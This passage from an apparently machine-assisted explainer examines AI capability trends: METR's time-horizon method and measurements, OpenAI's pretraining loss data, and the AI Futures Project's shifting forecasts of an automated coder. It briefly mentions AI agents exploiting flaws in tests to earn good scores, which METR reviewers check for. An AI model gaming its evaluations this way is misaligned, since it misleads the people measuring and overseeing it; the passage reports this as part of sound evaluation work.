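Better evidence would come from tasks in which AI has to find out what people want. The 56% pass rate in the specification audit is one such measure, but it comes from a single model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the most capable models were good at keeping specifications meaningful, while cheaper models were adequate only for proofs that someone else had planned. If this skill keeps improving along with general ability, the skeptics' strongest objection will weaken.

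## Measured trends in task length and training loss

Two measurements track how fast AI's general ability is improving. Time horizons measure the length of the software tasks AI can complete. Training loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular jobs. Both improved quickly in 2026, but experts disagree about how well either one indicates whether AI can do a software engineer's whole job.

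### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives most of them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the time its own quality checks took.

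An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b* × log₂(*H*/*t*))).

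Here *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

For example, METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon, 137 minutes at 50% success and about 26 minutes at 80%, imply that *b* is about 0.58. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that its 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

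A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

### The measurements so far

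In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With models from late 2025 included, the same method gave a doubling time of 196 days (95% confidence interval 162 to 223). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170.

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged but made recent progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

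| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

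The figures for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considered them the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so in November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

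### From a working week to a working year

If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, its value after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose *H*₀ is 40 hours in November 2026, in line with the latest measurements, and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 50, which takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. That is about 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than 39 months if it doubles every seven.

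Requiring 80% success instead of 50% means starting from a shorter task length. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.3 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds today, the 80% horizon is about 7.6 hours, and reaching 2,000 hours takes 8 doublings instead of 5.6.

| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| 80% | July 2029 | July 2031 |

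Three of the four dates fall before the end of 2030. Requiring the higher success rate delays the date by about 10 months at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one. If the true starting horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, every date would be one doubling time later. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a range of 3.6 doublings. Uncertainty of that size could move the date by more than a year, even if everyone agreed on the pace.

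The calculation with the 80% horizon assumes that it grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR says the two trends have been very similar and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. But a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* thought the two had started to diverge in newer models such as Opus 4.6. The figures for Mythos Preview don't clearly support this. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was just over 3 hours, a ratio of at least 5.2. That minimum is close to the ratio for GPT-5, but the true ratio could be larger.

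Marcus considers even 80% reliability too low and wants to see results for 95% and 99%, because poor reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. Reliability matters less where a tool such as a proof assistant can easily check the result, but 80% may be useless if a mistake could lose customers' money.

A horizon of a working year would refer to how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR wouldn't classify a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Using these horizons to forecast a date for the automated coder requires further assumptions, which the AI Futures Project builds into its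 models.

### Tidy tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's clearly defined, automatically scored tasks make the benchmark nearly worthless as evidence that AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and ordinary work: the AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and rarely faces serious consequences for a single mistake. Witkin also objects that the people whose completion times served as the human baseline were few and unrepresentative.

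METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and its own research found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It defends the trend more than the horizon lengths, and it also found exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there were longer or shorter. If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor, forecasts based on them would give the wrong dates, but the measured growth rate would still be right.

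AI companies have begun to publish data that can test this defense. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company completed research tasks by themselves.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results are far below METR's. An AI with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks should complete well over half of four-hour tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

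The gap is even wider at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, perhaps tenfold, because newcomers supplied its human times. A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one.

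That calculation holds only if the gap stays the same, and Naam argues that it is growing. A rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates suggests that whether it is growing depends on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. If each of the two ranges is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through March's two points reaches 50% success at a task length of about 50 minutes, and October's curve reaches it at about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The task length at 50% success therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the task length at 80% success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March.

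Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% crossings lie far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported, so small errors could change them a lot. Still, the pattern could explain why people inside the same company disagree. A researcher who gives agents hard tasks and keeps the successes has seen rapid improvement since March, while one who needs every result to be reliable may have noticed little improvement.

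Tests outside the AI companies also show a gap between general ability scores and performance on real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability.

METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design tests of AI and score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. A year earlier, METR had judged every model's test designs clearly below its standard, but according to Faisal it rated those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for them.

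### A shortage of long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% at task lengths with hardly any data, and many curves fit almost equally well. This is why the intervals for early 2026 models are so wide.

The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, advised in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Lee reports that David Rein, also of METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

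METR has responded by adding tasks. The January revision reduced the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, and the November update went much further. But people would need weeks to complete the longest new tasks, so most of the human times are estimates. If experts tend to overestimate how long such work takes, the recent horizons are also too long. An error that affected all long tasks equally would distort comparisons among the newest models less than comparisons with models from 2023, which METR tested on short tasks whose human times were mostly measured.

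The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides an independent comparison. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without help was doubling about every eight months. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the best models' success rate had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. The institute's doubling time is longer than METR's estimate of seven months for the period since 2019, and nearly twice METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the institute's figure predates the models of 2026. The comparison supports the claim of exponential growth more strongly than it supports any particular rate.

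### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring can also reward work that an employer would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of open-source projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems. The rejected changes solved the stated problem but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions.

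METR doesn't dispute this. In its follow-up work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Its reviewers can catch an agent that cheats, but a correct program still counts as a success even if it is badly organized.

Poor code quality matters more in long projects. An engineer can quickly tidy up an hour's worth of careless code, but in a program that other people will extend for years, each careless part makes later changes harder. The gap between passing the tests and producing acceptable work could therefore widen as tasks get longer, in which case subtracting a fixed number of doublings would be too optimistic. However, reviewers' objections to style are fairly easy to state as instructions, and some may disappear once an agent has better guidance about a project's conventions.

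### Exponential or faster growth

In 2025, METR compared several curves with its data from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected a logistic trend, in which growth slows and levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. It noted that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the predicted plateau. The exponential curve's good fit is therefore weak evidence about whether growth will level off later.

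Since then, the estimated doubling time has been shorter when measured from more recent years: 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. Growth could be speeding up continuously, or it could have switched once to a faster exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found evidence of a speed-up when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

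The November doubling time of 3.6 months fits a single change in the growth rate better than continuous acceleration. It is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for models since 2024. The two estimates are based on different tasks, so the comparison neither shows nor rules out continuous acceleration.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, as in the OECD's accelerating scenario, the length of task AI can do grows from a working week to a working year in about 18 months, instead of the 23 it would take if every doubling took four months. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite task length, which makes sense only if AI can by then do any task of this kind, however long.

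Whether AI progress keeps speeding up depends on why it sped up. Naam reports that METR found that Anthropic's internal index of AI ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change by October 2026. If so, better AI could keep shortening the doubling time. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending can't keep growing faster forever, so if they are right, the extra speed is more likely to fade.

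### What training loss measures

Time horizons depend on which tasks METR chooses. Training loss avoids this problem because the only task involved is prediction. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and rises as *p* falls. For example, if a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity.

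OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the test loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The third column of the next table converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token, *e*^(−loss).

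| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model behind the mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 multiplies the probability the model assigns to an exact 100-token passage by *e*²³, or about ten billion.

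Most of the improvement in training loss since GPT-4 came in a few months. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This roughly matches the published figures, in which loss fell by about 0.08 in the four years to the end of 2025, or 0.02 a year, and then by about 0.15 in 2026.

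### Why scaling laws suggested a slowdown

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and the size of the model, in charts that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. A common form of the law for compute is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is the compute and *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable. *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each multiplication of compute by the same factor removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor.

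In a hypothetical example, the loss starts 0.5 above the floor, *α* is 0.1, and compute grows fourfold every year. The remaining gap shrinks by about 13% a year, since 4^(−0.1) is about 0.87, so the loss falls by 0.065 in the first year, 0.056 in the second and 0.049 in the third. With any steady growth in compute, the formula predicts smaller gains each year, the opposite of a sevenfold increase in speed.

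The acceleration is consistent with the law, which describes what happens when developers scale up a fixed method. They can do better by expanding compute unusually fast or by finding better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. If the investments produced a one-time gain, the decline could soon slow again. Forecasters who expect AI to contribute more and more to the research have a reason to think the faster decline will continue.

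Some of the acceleration could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for changing how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the models of 2024 and 2025 look worse than they were and understate the earlier trend. That could make the factor of seven too high, but it wouldn't explain the fall within 2026 if the later models all use the same tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Zvi doubts it, but notes that the sample of test code is small.

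### Training loss and engineering ability

The record weakens one argument for stagnation, that larger models and longer training will stop bringing improvements. At OpenAI, pretraining brought larger improvements in 2026 than in the preceding years. Other companies have not published similar data, and comparing companies would be difficult because they train and test their models on different text.

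Training loss alone is a poor guide to engineering ability. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but METR's time horizon rose roughly 100-fold, from 3.5 minutes to about six hours. The gains came from later stages of training and from letting models reason before they answer, neither of which lowers the loss. A forecaster who tracked only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that AI was stagnating, although it was becoming useful for programming during that time.

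A particular loss also doesn't indicate which abilities a model will have. OpenAI says nobody could have known in advance that breakthroughs in mathematics would appear near 0.76. It expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The loss is measured on code, so it is closer to a measure of software engineering than loss on ordinary prose would be. But a model can predict the next line of the online shop's refund program without being able to determine whether the shop should refund a voucher in cash.

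Even a flat loss curve would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows where the floor *E* lies. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small improvement corresponding to a larger gain in ability. A slower decline in 2027 could therefore mean that pretraining has run out of improvements or that the remaining ones are unusually valuable. Researchers would have to test the models on actual work to find out which.

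## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding

Predicting the date of the automated coder from the trend in task length requires assumptions about how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's engineers, and about whether the trend will speed up. The AI Futures Project states its assumptions and attaches probabilities to the resulting dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the group and produces its forecasts with Eli Lifland and others. Their dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

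| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superhuman AI researcher could replace a company's researchers as well as its coders. Both milestones are harder than the automated coder, so the dates in the top and bottom rows imply somewhat earlier dates for automated coding.

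### The scenario's year and its authors' medians

The group became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future that they presented as their best guess. In the story, the leading AI company starts using superhuman coders widely in March 2027, and AI then takes over its research. 2027 was the group's modal year, the single year they considered most likely, but their medians were later. Many readers nevertheless concluded that the group was confident about 2027.

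The mode and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% spread thinly over later decades or never. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029 (the median).

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His median was 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

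The Guardian and The Independent reported a large delay after the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025. The group objected that both newspapers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the output of a new model, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had still moved substantially in nine months, from 2028 to December 2030.

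### FutureSearch's case for 2033

The scenario's dates came from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder must complete coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer and be efficient enough for 5% of the company's compute to run 30 copies for every human engineer. An automated coder can be much slower and less efficient.

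Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. One extended METR's trend in task length. The other started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, then added the time it would need to master everything else that real jobs demand. The two methods gave medians of 2027 or 2028. After allowing for factors the methods left out, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028.

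FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also used the RE-Bench method, but its final median was 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz attributes the difference mainly to four of the steps after RE-Bench. The next table gives the estimated length of each step in months, assuming the 2024 pace of progress.

| Remaining step | Lifland and Jurkovic, average | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
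| Engineering complexity | 3 | 11 |
| Work without quick feedback | 4.5 | 18.3 |
| Cost and speed | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Other difficulties | 4.3 | 14.7 |

Engineering complexity means changing more than 20,000 lines of code in a program of more than 500,000. Lifland and Jurkovic treated this as another trend that would continue. FutureSearch thought that such changes are a different kind of task from small ones, and that AI companies might have to create artificial examples of good large changes to train on.

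The largest disagreement was about work without quick feedback. Many real projects start from a vague description and have no quick tests that developers could use to train AI. Schwarz argues that if a project takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or to find out whether an AI's attempt worked. This could make it hard to develop AI for such projects quickly.

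Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate that the price of a given amount of AI output falls about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. Of the difficulties other than cost, FutureSearch was most concerned about communication, since many agents working on one project have to agree on an approach, divide up the work and combine the results.

The four differences add up to 39 months. FutureSearch was slightly more optimistic than Lifland and Jurkovic about the growth in task length, so the dispute was about how much of an engineer's job METR's tasks leave out. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks give FutureSearch some support, because agents still failed at most of the four- to eight-hour ones in October 2026. But their success rate had more than doubled since March, so the missing abilities were improving.

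In April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its forecast for the superhuman coder to 2031, from the 2032 given by its calculation. FutureSearch cited events that resembled the AI 2027 scenario, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. It still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and conflicts with government to slow AI companies down. Without the superhuman coder's requirements on cost and speed, the date might be up to a year earlier.

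### From effective compute to a date

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting methods with a single model, which *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. The model is built around effective compute, which combines the two ways of making AI more capable: more computing power for training and better training methods. If a company uses four times as much compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

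The calculation starts with forecasts of how quickly the leading company's compute and research staff will grow. It then relates effective compute to METR's time horizons. Each forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace the company's coders. Extending the relationship to that horizon gives the effective compute needed for an automated coder.

The model next covers how AI helps with its own development. AI agents add to the coding work of the company's engineers, so researchers can set up more experiments. The experiments lead to better methods, which raise effective compute and produce more capable agents. The need for chips to run experiments weakens this loop, because faster coding doesn't supply any. The loop also weakens as researchers use up the easy improvements and new ones become harder to find.

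The model treats the ability to choose and interpret experiments as a separate skill, called "research taste". Once AI has automated coding, further acceleration depends mostly on how quickly the AI's taste improves. In the model's median case, taste alone would not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings became faster.

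The group runs the calculation many times with different values for each assumption to produce a probability distribution. It warns that only some of the values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

### Why the dates moved later in December 2025

With Lifland's median values, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 under the old time-horizon method to December 2031 under the new model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of these roughly five years to a smaller benefit from AI's help with research before coding is fully automated. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the limited supply of chips for experiments, and revised estimates, mostly of the horizon trend.

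Part of the first change corrected a programming error. Suppose AI currently makes research 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway to that milestone, the intended formula gives a speed-up of 1.87, but the program calculated 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the error had shifted the median by about nine months.

The later dates therefore reflected flaws in the first model more than AI progress in 2025. Lifland had been right to distrust that model. He distrusted the new one too, and moved its date from late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 despite an intuition that automated coding could not be more than five years away.

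Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because AI companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning as rapidly as they had been. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks and developers reward its successes. Kokotajlo listed the evidence that would change the forecast, including faster growth in task length and better data on how much AI speeds up coding.

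### Shorter dates in April 2026

Three months later, the expected slowdown had not appeared. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added METR's revised measurements and three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

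A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, the baseline in LEAP's survey that month. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out changes in compute and AI's help with research. Reaching a horizon of one year takes log₂(2,000/1.5) ≈ 10.4 doublings, or 41.5 months at 4 months each. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter, *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months, so the same 10.4 doublings take 26.6 months.

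| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | May 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| 1 year | January 2031 | September 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 years | September 2031 | March 2030 | August 2028 |
| 100 years | January 2034 | December 2031 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo's two changes move the date from September 2031 to September 2029 if growth is exponential. The faster doubling accounts for about 18 of those 24 months, and the lower requirement for the other 6.

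The last column depends on an assumption that data can hardly settle yet. If the doublings keep getting shorter, the required horizon barely matters, and requiring 100 years instead of one delays the date by only seven months. The group finds shortening doublings plausible because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which requires the measured horizon to become infinite. A skeptic can accept every METR measurement, assume steady doublings, and arrive at a date several years later. In December, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend in the full model with an exponential one, which moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Setting the doubling time to about 4 months brought it back to 2030.

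Revenue influenced the April forecast as well. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to the views of researchers inside AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August, the group considered its reliance on time horizons a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods and gave the most weight to the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

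An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If uplift is now *U*₀ and this added part doubles every *d* months, uplift after *t* months is

*U*(*t*) = 1 + (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

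| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | March 2030 |

The forecast date for automated coding depends little on how much uplift is assumed to be required. The requirement is 32 in the full model's median case, and using that figure delays the date by less than four months. This is an advantage over forecasting from time horizons, where plausible requirements range from a month to a century.

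The current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is between these results, but closer to METR's.

The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave 1.25 in September 2025 and, seven months later, 4. The amount above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies that it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower.

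However, the surveys are hard to compare. The 1.25 figure is the median among people selected for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. They point out that a constant bias would not create a trend, but the bias could easily have grown as enthusiasm for coding agents spread through the company.

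Steady growth in uplift also requires AI to take over the hardest parts of the job on schedule. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, an uplift of 2 would mean that AI did half the work, and an uplift of 20 would mean that it did 95%. Some of the remaining work, such as working out requirements, might stay slow long after AI writes all the code. The full model allows for difficult tasks that AI masters late, but the forecasters have to estimate how many there are.

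### Extrapolating revenue

The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue to predict when it will first have an automated coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of general AI ability, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August. The AI Futures Project extends this relationship until revenue reaches the level that each forecaster expects at that milestone.

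Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected this to slow and assumed growth of five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, another tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months, so a forecaster who misjudges the required revenue by a factor of ten gets the date wrong by more than a year. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sells to customers instead of using for research.

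All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the values for each method and, as the group admits, may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before choosing values for the full version.

As another check, Kokotajlo compared actual events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The group calculated that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

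### Disagreement inside the group

In August, the three forecasters shared a model and had read the same evidence, but their distributions were far apart.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

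The forecasters differed most in how much they trusted the model. Kokotajlo adopted its result almost unchanged. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%, partly because AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Lifland again allowed for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Although he belongs to one of the most aggressive forecasting groups, he left a 10% chance that automated coding would take more than 44 years.

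Readers commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not getting closer as their dates approached. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed between 2027 and 2030 from November 2020 to January 2026, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and had fallen to 2031 by April 2025.

A forecaster commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but moved close to Lifland's on both automated coding and AGI after looking at the numbers more carefully.

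The August post also changed what all of these dates mean. The group had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. It now forecasts what would happen if companies advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or an agreement to slow down could delay automated coding without proving the forecasts wrong.

### The November 2026 update

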